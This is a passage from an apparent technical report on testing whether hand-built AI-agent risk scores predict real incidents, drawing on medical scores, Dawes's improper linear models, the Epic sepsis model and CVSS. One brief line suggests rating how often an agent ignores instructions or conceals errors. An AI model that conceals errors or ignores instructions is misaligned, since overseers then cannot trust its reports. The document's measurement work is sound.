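Neither method can correct a poor ranking. Logistic recalibration with a positive slope keeps all cases in the same order, and isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two cases. If the company's score ranks a dangerous agent below a harmless one, the dangerous agent's recalibrated probability will be no higher than the harmless one's.

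Recalibration also requires data that can't then be used to test the result. The company took its new probabilities of 0.5%, 2% and 7% from the 2,000 deployments, so they match those deployments perfectly, but this isn't evidence that they will match the next 2,000. Logistic recalibration likewise always produces an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to fit it.

The usual solution is to fit the probabilities on one set of cases and test them on another. *Cite What You Explore* fitted its correction on one part of the data and applied it unchanged to the rest. If the company split its deployments in half, however, each half would have about 16 incidents. With seven incidents in 100 high-scoring deployments, the interval for that group would widen to between 3% and 14%. The company would do better to fit the probabilities on all of this year's deployments and test them on next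 year's.

### How many incidents a test needs

The precision of a calibration test depends much more on the number of events (cases with the outcome) than on the total number of cases. The older rule of thumb comes from work such as *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which repeatedly drew samples from a large dataset to see how sample size affected the measured performance of six published models. The paper concluded that external validation needs at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. At an incident rate of 1.6%, the company would need 6,250 deployments to expect 100 incidents and 12,500 to expect 200.

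Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary. They recommend deciding how narrow the confidence interval for each measure should be, calculating the sample size each one requires, and using the largest. Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do.

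| Measure | Target width of 95% interval | Patients needed | Patients who deteriorate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

A study could therefore be large enough to show that a model ranks patients well but too small to show whether its probabilities are right. Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 studies of the same model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, assuming its probabilities were exactly correct. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rates ranged from about 60% to 100%. Many of these studies would have made this well-calibrated model look badly calibrated.

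The company's data have the same weakness. The 95% interval for the panel's slope of 0.84 runs from about 0.55 to 1.14, so the true slope could easily be 1. If the mix of deployments stayed the same, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.3 would take about 7,700 deployments and 123 incidents. The same precision required more than three times as many events for the covid-19 model, so the number of events needed differs between scores. For an outcome that occurs once in a million deployments, collecting even 100 events would be infeasible.

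### Whether acting on the score helps

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for a decision. Decision-curve analysis compares acting on the score with two simple policies, acting on every case and acting on none. It begins with the lowest probability of harm at which action is worthwhile, t. If the company would carry out at most 20 reviews to catch one incident, t is 5%, and it is in effect treating one caught incident as worth 19 unnecessary reviews. The net benefit of a policy is:

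Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of deployments the company reviews that would have had an incident, FP is the number it reviews that wouldn't have, and n is the total number of deployments. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 deployments if the company reviews every deployment whose predicted probability of an incident is at least t.

| Threshold, t | Using observed rates | Using the panel's probabilities | Reviewing all | Reviewing none |
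| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.1 | −7.4 | −35.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | −3.3 | −93.3 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, using the observed rates means reviewing only the high group. The result of 2.1 is equivalent to catching about two incidents per 1,000 deployments with no unnecessary reviews. At 0.2%, reviews are so small a burden compared with incidents that the company should review every deployment, and at 10% they are so large a burden that it should review none. The score improves decisions only between those extremes. The comparison also unfairly favors the observed rates, because they come from the same deployments used to test them.

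The panel's probabilities do worse than reviewing nothing at thresholds of both 5% and 10%, although they rank the deployments in the same order as the observed rates. At 5%, they lead the company to review 600 medium-risk deployments that don't warrant it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a real case involving two models of heart disease risk in the United Kingdom. The AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the other model.

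The threshold must depend on the downsides and benefits of acting, including how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that has a 1% chance of a side effect as bad as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, a company whose reviewers miss half of all dangers should set its threshold twice as high as one whose reviewers miss none, if the reviews cost the same. Since people disagree about such downsides, analysts plot a decision curve, which shows the net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds.

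### When the base rate shifts

Probabilities that are correct in one setting can be wrong in another where harm is more or less common. Suppose the company begins to sell its agents to businesses with three times the incident rate, 4.8% instead of 1.6%. If the only difference is how common incidents are, the company can correct its probabilities with Bayes' rule. Writing π₀ for the old base rate and π₁ for the new one:

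New odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

The odds of an incident rise by a factor of about 3.1 in every group. The probability rises from 0.5% to 1.5% in the low group, from 2% to 6.0% in the medium group, and from 7% to 18.9% in the high group. With a review threshold of 5%, the medium group should now go to review as well.

This correction also carries over errors in the original estimates. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error stays the same size in log-odds but may grow or shrink in probability. The panel estimated 1% for the low group when the true rate was 0.5%. After the correction, its estimate would be 3.0%, against a true rate of 1.5%.

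The formula assumes label shift, meaning that the spread of scores hasn't changed among deployments that have incidents or among those that don't. This assumption would fail if attackers learned to exploit agents with few tools, because more of the incidents would then come from low-scoring deployments. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that label shift leaves the c statistic (AUC) unchanged, so the company can partly check the assumption. If the c statistic at the new businesses were clearly different from 0.76, the correction would be unsafe. The correction could still be unsafe if the c statistic were unchanged, and it also requires a reliable estimate of the new base rate.

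### When acting on the score changes the outcomes

So far the company has recorded incidents without acting on the scores. Suppose it now reviews all 200 high-scoring deployments, and the reviews prevent ten of that group's 14 incidents. By preventing those incidents, the reviews lower the high group's rate to 2%, the same as the medium group's, and lower the c statistic from 0.76 to 0.67, which makes the score appear to have become worse.

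An analyst who recalibrated the score on these results would give the high group a probability of 2%. With a threshold of 5%, the company would stop the reviews, and the incidents would return. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes this danger for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. Refitting the score to the later outcomes could then make the same women look safe without aspirin.

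Stable calibration is not reassuring either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, and nothing else about the population changes, then acting on it has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed or the change had no effect. In the company's case, if 7% of high-scoring deployments still had incidents after review, and nothing else had changed, the reviews would not have prevented any incidents.

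A score can appear to improve because people are using it harmfully. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and improves the model's discrimination.

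A release gate also limits what the company can check, because an agent that it never releases can't have an incident in use. If the company blocks every agent that scores 60 or more, it will never learn whether 7% of them would have caused harm or none would have. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem in medicine. If a model rules out a group of patients for a form of life support, improvements in the technology that would have helped them may go unnoticed.

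### Silent running and randomised use

The simplest way to keep a score from affecting its own test is to hide it. In silent running, software calculates and stores the score for real cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees it. The company's first year was a silent run. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, list what hospitals can learn this way, including discrimination, calibration, net benefit, differences between groups of patients and the number of alerts staff would receive. Silent running can't show whether outcomes improve when staff act on the alerts.

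Standards for silent tests are still weak. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a global review which found that hospitals vary hugely in how they run these tests and which measures they use. For AI agents, a silent test can't show how a score will perform once it is used to decide which agents developers may release, because developers have no reason to game a score that nobody uses. A silent test of a release gate also requires releasing agents that the gate would have blocked. That may be acceptable when the likely harm is a wrong booking, but not when it is helping someone build a weapon.

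Once a score is in use, randomisation can separate its accuracy from its effects. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random sample of cases that nobody scores and that receive standard care. Analysts then update the score using only these cases. The sample has to be random because the cases that people score and then choose to leave alone mostly have low scores.

A holdout set raises an obvious ethical problem, since its members lose whatever protection the score offers. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives give everyone inaccurate scores. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-chosen holdout size lets the total cost grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size, so a population eight times as large would have only four times the cost. Small organisations benefit least. If the invented company held out 10% of its deployments,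 the holdout set would include about 20 a year that would have scored 60 or more, and the company could expect one or two incidents among them. It would need ten years to collect as much evidence about that group as it got from one silent year.

To find out whether using the score reduces harm, the company would need to compare outcomes with and without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a field experiment in which a judge received risk scores for randomly selected defendants and decided the other cases without them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers instead of patients, so that some have access to the model and others don't. The same design would suit a company with many review teams, because a reviewer who has seen scores for some agents may start to judge the others differently, which would make it harder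 to measure the score's effect by comparing that reviewer's cases.

### Why validation expires

Even a large, well-designed test covers only one place and period, which is why *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no model can be validated once and for all. It gives examples of how much performance can vary.

Populations differ between places. When researchers tested a model of covid-19 deaths in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, they estimated that a new group might have anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times as many deaths as the model predicted. Measurements differ too. A model that detected hip fractures from X-rays had a c statistic of 0.78, but this fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when researchers compared patients with similar personal characteristics and similar details such as the type of scanner. Conditions also change over time. At the start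 of one ten-year study, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its c statistic showed no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only how well it ranked patients would have missed the growing overestimate.

Proponents of this argument still see value in validation, even if every test is out of date by the time anyone relies on it. They accept that good results from dozens of varied places would be important and reassuring, though not a guarantee for the next place. They recommend testing a model locally before using it, monitoring it afterwards and updating it when its calibration worsens.

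For scores of AI systems, the evidence may go out of date much faster. A company can replace the model inside an agent overnight without changing the agent's tools or autonomy rating, so the score stays the same while the agent's behaviour changes. The formula can also change, and outcomes that support version 0.5 of AIVSS would not automatically support version 0.8. An organisation that has kept the original indicators can rescore its old cases with the new formula and compare the results with the recorded outcomes. This is a fair test only if the designers didn't use those outcomes when they revised the formula.

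## Outcome studies in psychology and medicine

A formula can predict outcomes even if nobody fitted its weights to data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) distinguishes proper linear models, which are weighted sums whose weights are chosen to match recorded outcomes as closely as possible, from improper ones, whose weights are set in some other way, such as by intuition, equally or at random. A hand-built score that adds weighted indicators is therefore an improper linear model.

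### Equal weights and random weights

Faculty in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated 111 of their graduate students. Dawes predicted these ratings from three facts in the students' applications: admission test scores, undergraduate grades and how selective their colleges were. He standardised the three predictors (rescaled them to have the same average and spread) and added them with equal weights. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for weights fitted to half the students and tested on the rest, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings.

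In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared the same methods in five studies. They also tested a formula for each judge, with the weights that best reproduced that judge's predictions. For each study, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each predictor raised or lowered the score. The table shows the average correlation between each method's predictions and the real outcomes.

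| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Formula imitating judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
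| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights predicted better than the human judges in every row, and better than fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison. Random weights did about as well as the formulas that imitated the judges, so the judges' sense of which predictors mattered most added little accuracy.

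The five rows provide less evidence than they appear to, because two use the same 90 students and the experimenters calculated the ellipses' values from a formula. The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.56, so the committee may not have been worse than the equal weights. The judges also had to work from the same coded facts as the formulas, whereas a safety reviewer who reads an agent's logs has information that no indicator records. These studies therefore don't show that a formula would beat that reviewer.

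Even the successful formulas left most of the variation in outcomes unexplained. In the study of psychiatric patients, if the two diagnoses were equally common and the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the correlations would correspond to c statistics of about 0.66 for the judges, 0.70 for equal weights and 0.77 for fitted weights.

In a simpler case, 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Fitted models classified about 78% correctly, and the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly. Only nine of the officers did better than the ratio.

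### Why crude weights can be enough

Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated each case's overall severity. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a fitted combination of the coded features did predict survival. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that accurate prediction depends mostly on choosing the right variables, which can then simply be added up.

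Adding works because several weak indicators that point the right way reinforce one another. If M standardised indicators have correlations r₁ to r_M with the outcome, and an average correlation of r̄ with one another, their plain sum has this correlation with the outcome:

r = (r₁ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

If three indicators each correlate at 0.3 with harm and at 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates with harm at 0.44. If the designers reversed one of the three by mistake, the correlation would fall to 0.19. Reversing an indicator thus weakens a score far more than getting a weight somewhat wrong. CORTEX has a more serious fault in its regulatory oversight modifier, which raises the risk score when policies are better audited, than in its doubtful weights.

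Moderate errors in the weights matter less because different weighted sums of the same indicators tend to agree. If X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93. Fitted weights are also unstable in small samples, and Dawes puts their break-even point with equal weights at 15 to 20 cases per predictor. Equal weights did better in the grade studies, which had nine students per predictor, while fitted weights did clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients per predictor.

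The argument weakens when indicators are negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the two sums above correlate at only 0.50, so the choice between them matters much more. Selection can produce such correlations. If a department admits students with either high grades or high test scores, the admitted students with lower grades will tend to have higher test scores. A release gate would produce a similar pattern among released AI agents, because an agent with high autonomy can pass only if its other ratings are low. The weights could therefore matter more among released agents, which are the only ones whose incidents the company can observe.

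Two versions of a score that correlate highly can also agree more on the overall ranking than on which agents fall above a threshold. Suppose a company blocks the riskiest tenth of its agents. If the scores follow bell curves and the two versions correlate at 0.80, each version would block only about 56% of the agents that the other blocks. Both might predict harm equally well overall, but for many developers, release would depend on which version the company happened to adopt.

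Critics in 1978 objected that correlation was the wrong test because it ignores how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most of these decisions are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places, for example, needs only a good ranking to choose the best applicants. That reply applies to a review queue but not to a release gate, because the number of agents that are safe to release isn't fixed in advance.

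### Products, exponentials and caps

These results don't automatically apply to CORTEX and AIVSS because neither is a plain sum, but the ellipse experiment provides some support for both scores. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products (ij + jk + ik). An equally weighted sum of the three had a correlation of 0.97 with these values. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that in computer simulations, equally weighted sums also closely matched other formulas, provided the formulas were conditionally monotone, meaning that raising any one indicator always moves the result in the same direction, whatever the values of the others.

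The CORTEX curve meets that condition for all likelihoods above zero. If all 30 possible combinations of its likelihood and impact ratings were equally common, the plain sum L + I would correlate at 0.93 with the product L×I and at 0.92 with U, the exponential of the product. So if the two ratings predict harm well, bending the curve the wrong way does little damage to the ranking, but the exponential also adds little to what a sum provides.

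The disagreement between the product and the sum is concentrated in a few important cases. A weakness with the highest impact and a likelihood of 0 ties for last place under the product but ranks above ten of the 30 combinations under the sum. Such cases barely affect an average correlation, but a severe danger with no incidents on record is one of the main things a safety reviewer would want to find.

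Some dangers arise only when two conditions hold together, as when an agent is unsupervised and can also change company data. If each condition counts for one point, that agent scores 2 and every other agent scores 0 or 1, so a sum still ranks it first. Dawes adds that measurement error blurs the sharp boundaries of rules that require both conditions, which makes a linear approximation such as a sum more accurate. If assessors often misjudge whether an agent is supervised, a multiplicative rule loses much of its advantage.

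A cap preserves the order of cases below the limit but gives every case above it the same value. The invented company caps reported incidents at 10 per 1,000 sessions, so agents with 12 and 100 get the same rating. This would barely change a correlation if few agents exceeded the cap, but the tied agents are the ones with the most incidents. AIVSS has a similar problem at the top of its scale.

The AI scores also don't standardise their variables. Dawes writes that adding incomparable variables without doing so "would be nonsensical". In CORTEX, U varies so much more than the modifiers that it accounts for about 92% of the variance under the assumptions used earlier. AIVSS comes closer to his method by giving ten agent factors equal weight on the same three-level scale, though it then combines their sum with a CVSS score in a more complicated way. His results make it plausible that either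 score could order a review queue usefully, but they can't establish it. Every correlation in his table came from comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, and neither AI score has been tested that way.

### The Apgar score

Virginia Apgar, an American anaesthetist, published her score for newborns in 1953. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart activity, breathing, muscle tone, irritability and colour) and adds them up (Karolinska Institutet, 2020). The total runs from 0 to 10, and higher is healthier. This very simple formula gives equal weight to five rough ratings.

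In *The continuing value of the Apgar score*, Casey, McIntire and Leveno (2001) tested the score on births at a large public hospital between 1988 and 1998. They had Apgar scores and blood acidity measurements for 145,627 babies, and counted deaths in the first 28 days. Among babies born at term, 244 per 1,000 died if their score five minutes after birth was 0 to 3, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 if it was 7 to 10. Among premature babies, the rates were 315 and 5 per 1,000. Science Blog (2001) gives 72 per 1,000 for premature babies who scored 4 to 6.

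The score also compared well with a laboratory test, the acidity of umbilical cord blood, which some doctors had proposed as a more objective measure. Term babies with very acidic blood (a pH of 7.0 or less) had 180 times the usual risk of death, while those with the lowest Apgar scores had 1,460 times the usual risk. The choice of cut-offs may explain part of this gap, because a cut-off that picks out fewer and sicker babies will produce a larger relative risk. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a score based on judgment must be worse than a physical measurement.

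Later studies found the same gradient elsewhere. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Apgar scores and gestational age can forecast neonatal death* reports that in Swedish data on babies born at 28 to 31 weeks, those who scored 7 or 8 had 1.2 more deaths per 100 births than those who scored 9 or 10. The excess was 7.1 for scores of 4 to 6, 25.5 for 2 or 3, and 51.7 for 0 or 1.

A risk score's ranking carries over to new populations better than its probabilities do. *Five‐Minute Apgar Scores and Its Prognostic Value for Mortality and Severe Morbidity* followed 7,396 very premature babies in several countries.

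| Babies | Deaths counted | Low score | Died, low score | Died, score 7 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born at term, US hospital | First 28 days | 0 to 3 | 24.4% | 0.02% |
| Born at 26 to 36 weeks, US hospital | First 28 days | 0 to 3 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Very premature, several countries | In hospital | 0 to 6 | 35.7% | 6.9% |

A score of 7 or more is reassuring for a baby born at term. Among very premature babies, about one in 14 with such a score died, and these babies accounted for 406 of the group's 940 deaths. Using the same threshold to decide which babies need no further attention would therefore be reasonable for term babies but dangerous for very premature ones.

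National data in *Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China* show that many deaths can occur among babies with good scores, even when almost all of those babies survive. About 47% of babies who scored 0 to 3 at both one and five minutes died, compared with 0.05% of the nearly 6.5 million who scored 7 to 10 both times. But the second group was so large that it accounted for about 44% of all the deaths. Ranking the nine combinations of low, middle and high scores by death rate gives a c statistic of only about 0.77, although the full scale from 0 to 10 would probably do better. A score can therefore show an extreme relative risk and still have fairly ordinary discrimination.

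The Apgar score has also failed in uses for which nobody had validated it. *Association of Apgar scores with death and neurologic disability* (2009) notes that Virginia Apgar never meant it to predict anything beyond the period just after birth. Hankins, Raju and colleagues, in *The Apgar score*, write that people have used it inappropriately to predict specific neurological outcomes in term babies. The timing of the score also matters. In *Preterm Neonatal Mortality and Its Associated Factors in Ethiopia*, which pools several studies of premature babies, a five-minute score below 7 was associated with 1.8 times the risk of death after adjustment for other factors, while a one-minute score below 7 was associated with no clear increase.

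Apgar's five signs have an advantage over most indicators of AI risk. A weak heartbeat and poor breathing are symptoms of a baby already in trouble, and the deaths they predict mostly follow within days. High autonomy and access to tools are causes of danger rather than symptoms, and an agent may have both for years without incident. A rating of what an agent is doing now, such as how often it ignores instructions or conceals errors, would be closer to the Apgar score.

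### Early warning scores in hospitals

Hospitals use early warning scores to spot adult patients who are getting worse. Nurses typically record breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level every few hours. Each abnormal measurement adds points, and staff call a doctor when the total is high. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 articles that developed or tested these scores. Of the 34 articles that presented a new score, 29 derived it statistically, three relied on a panel of experts to choose the measurements and points, and two modified an existing score.

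One of the three expert-built scores is Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which researchers tested on outside data in 40 of the studies. Its designers based it on an earlier score derived from patient data, so it is not purely hand-built, and any success it has may be partly due to that earlier score.

Across all the scores, the c statistics in external validation studies ran from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.96. Much of this spread may come from differences between the studies rather than between the scores. Some studies predicted death within 24 hours, and others predicted death at any time during the hospital stay or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Gerry and colleagues judged the studies too different to combine.

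They also rated all 95 studies at high risk of bias. A quarter of the external validation studies included fewer than 35 patients who had the outcome, when the usual minimum is 100. Most studies that mentioned missing measurements dropped the incomplete records, which can distort results if nurses skip measurements for patients who seem well. About two thirds used one set of measurements per patient, usually the first, even though hospitals recalculate the score throughout a stay. No more than 15 of the 84 validation studies checked calibration, and none calculated net benefit.

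A score can also affect the outcome used to validate it. Doctors may move a patient to intensive care because the score is high, and a study that counts such transfers as deterioration will then record a correct prediction. Using death as the outcome reduces this problem, although successful treatment can still make the score look worse, as the invented company's reviews did.

By then, hospitals used these scores in daily care. British guidance requires them, and Gerry and colleagues estimate that staff worldwide use them hundreds of millions of times a year. Yet their review cites earlier reviews that found little evidence of clinical benefit. A score can therefore become standard practice, and go through dozens of validation studies, before anyone has shown that using it improves patients' outcomes.

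### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model's history shows how far a developer's figures can differ from what other people find, even when the developer has plenty of outcome data. It is not direct evidence about weights set by judgment, because Epic fitted the model to patient records.

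Epic reported c statistics between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found a c statistic of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis and 17% of those who didn't. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so for every 1,000 stays the model would catch 22 cases, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms.

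University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to the definition of the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted, which may be accurate without helping anyone. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a question less useful to hospitals.

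*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for this model from 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients. The combined c statistic was 0.65, and individual sites scored between 0.54 and 0.72, all below Epic's range. By contrast, Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care, achieved 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as the 0.80 that Epic had reported.

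Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and can be tuned to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Both versions give scores from 0 to 100.

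| Health system | Visits with sepsis | c statistic | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the results broadly matched Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. The old version also did better than in most earlier tests, with c statistics from 0.65 to 0.84, so the result depends on the patients and the testing method as well as the model. At Michigan, the new version's c statistic fell from 0.82 to 0.75 when the researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, instead of judging each visit as a whole.

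The thresholds transferred between sites much less well than the rankings did. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to act on scores of 14 or more and Emory on scores of 37 or more. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases using the same model. An AI company that adopts another company's release threshold along with its score takes the same risk. Even at the best site, about three quarters of the flagged patients didn't have sepsis.

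The new test also has weaknesses. The researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert can prompt. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the model had no usable score before the illness began. They didn't examine whether the model saves lives.

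### What made these tests possible

Few AI companies could record as many outcomes as the hospital researchers did. Wong and colleagues recorded 7,401 cases of sepsis, with no site collecting data for longer than about 18 months. The invented company, with 32 serious incidents a year, would need more than 230 years to record as many. It could test a score much sooner on minor failures such as wrong bookings, but that would not show whether the score predicts serious incidents.

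These studies also had outcomes that someone else had already defined and recorded. A death within 28 days of birth is hard to dispute, and hospitals record it whether or not anyone is studying the Apgar score. Sepsis is harder to define, and definitions differed enough to change the conclusion about how well Epic's model performed. "Serious AI incident" is even less clearly defined. A company that chooses the definition after seeing which agents scored highly could make almost any score look predictive.

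Newborn babies have changed little since 1953, so Casey and colleagues could describe the Apgar score as still relevant almost 50 years later. Hospital populations and treatments change faster, and Epic replaced its sepsis model after four years. AI agents can change faster still, so by the time a study has collected 12 months of incidents, the product it tested may no longer exist.

Finally, people with no stake in a score were able to test it. The Michigan researchers could find the gap without Epic's cooperation because their hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' records. With AI agents, the company that calculates the score often also holds the incident reports and decides who may see them. Outside researchers would need the scores calculated before each release and records of what the agents later did, including agents that had no incidents.

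## Software vulnerability scores compared with actual attacks

Software security already has many of the records needed for such tests. Public databases list hundreds of thousands of flaws with their CVSS scores, including the large majority with no known attacks. Several organisations also record which flaws attackers use. Researchers can therefore compare CVSS, which experts designed, with actual attacks and with scores fitted to attack data. The results are also relevant to AIVSS, which starts from a CVSS score.

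### How CVSS produces a number

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains CVSS. In version 3, an assessor chooses a category for each of eight properties of a flaw, and a fixed table turns the categories into numbers. Three properties describe the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Four describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a victim has to do something (UI). The eighth, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies. When Scope is Unchanged, the formula is:

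Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

Suppose anyone on the internet can easily take full control of a system, without an account or a victim's help. C, I and A are each 0.56, which gives an impact of 5.87. The other four values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of 3.89. Impact and exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, the highest possible score when Scope is Unchanged. If the attack needed special preparation, AC would fall from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score would fall to 8.1.

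*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes where these constants came from. In 2014 and 2015, members of FIRST's CVSS working group labelled a set of real flaws with severity levels from Low to Critical. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would score each flaw within its assigned level. The mathematicians couldn't find one that always did, so the specification allows a deviation of up to 0.5 points. FIRST didn't publish the data needed to repeat this work.

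The version 3 equation was therefore fitted to expert labels rather than to data on actual attacks. It resembles the formulas that Dawes and Corrigan built to imitate human judges, and it can reproduce the experts' mistakes as accurately as their knowledge.

Version 4, released in 2023, replaces the equation with a ranking. FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare examples from different groups. It calculated the order of the groups from their answers, and experts chose where each severity band should begin. FIRST then spread the groups in each band across the band's range of scores, with small adjustments for differences within a group. The order comes from expert judgement, but the distance between two scores depends partly on how many groups are in the band.

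### The criticism from Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made some of the best-known criticisms of CVSS in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). One of them, Art Manion, had contributed to CVSS himself, as he notes in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017).

One objection is that the formula does arithmetic on ordinal categories. The specification doesn't explain why an attack from an adjacent network is worth 0.62, why it makes sense to multiply that by a number for privileges, or why the formula for a changed Scope has a term raised to the 15th power. Mell and colleagues, one of whom also led the Carnegie Mellon critique, agree that such mathematics is invalid in most cases. They argue that it is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws, because the equation can then be treated as a black box that needs to be tested but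 doesn't need to be explained.

The researchers asked 12 members of the working group to compare pairs drawn from 66 flaw types, which covered 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. They merged the answers into one ranking and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that was consistent with it. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one type was in the wrong severity band, with a CVSS score of 6.8 when the experts' ranking implied 7.2.

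These differences are small partly because the method started from the CVSS scores and changed them only as much as the experts' ranking required. The result shows that the equation orders common flaws much as its maintainers would. It doesn't test the other 2,430 combinations that can score above zero, or show whether the maintainers are right.

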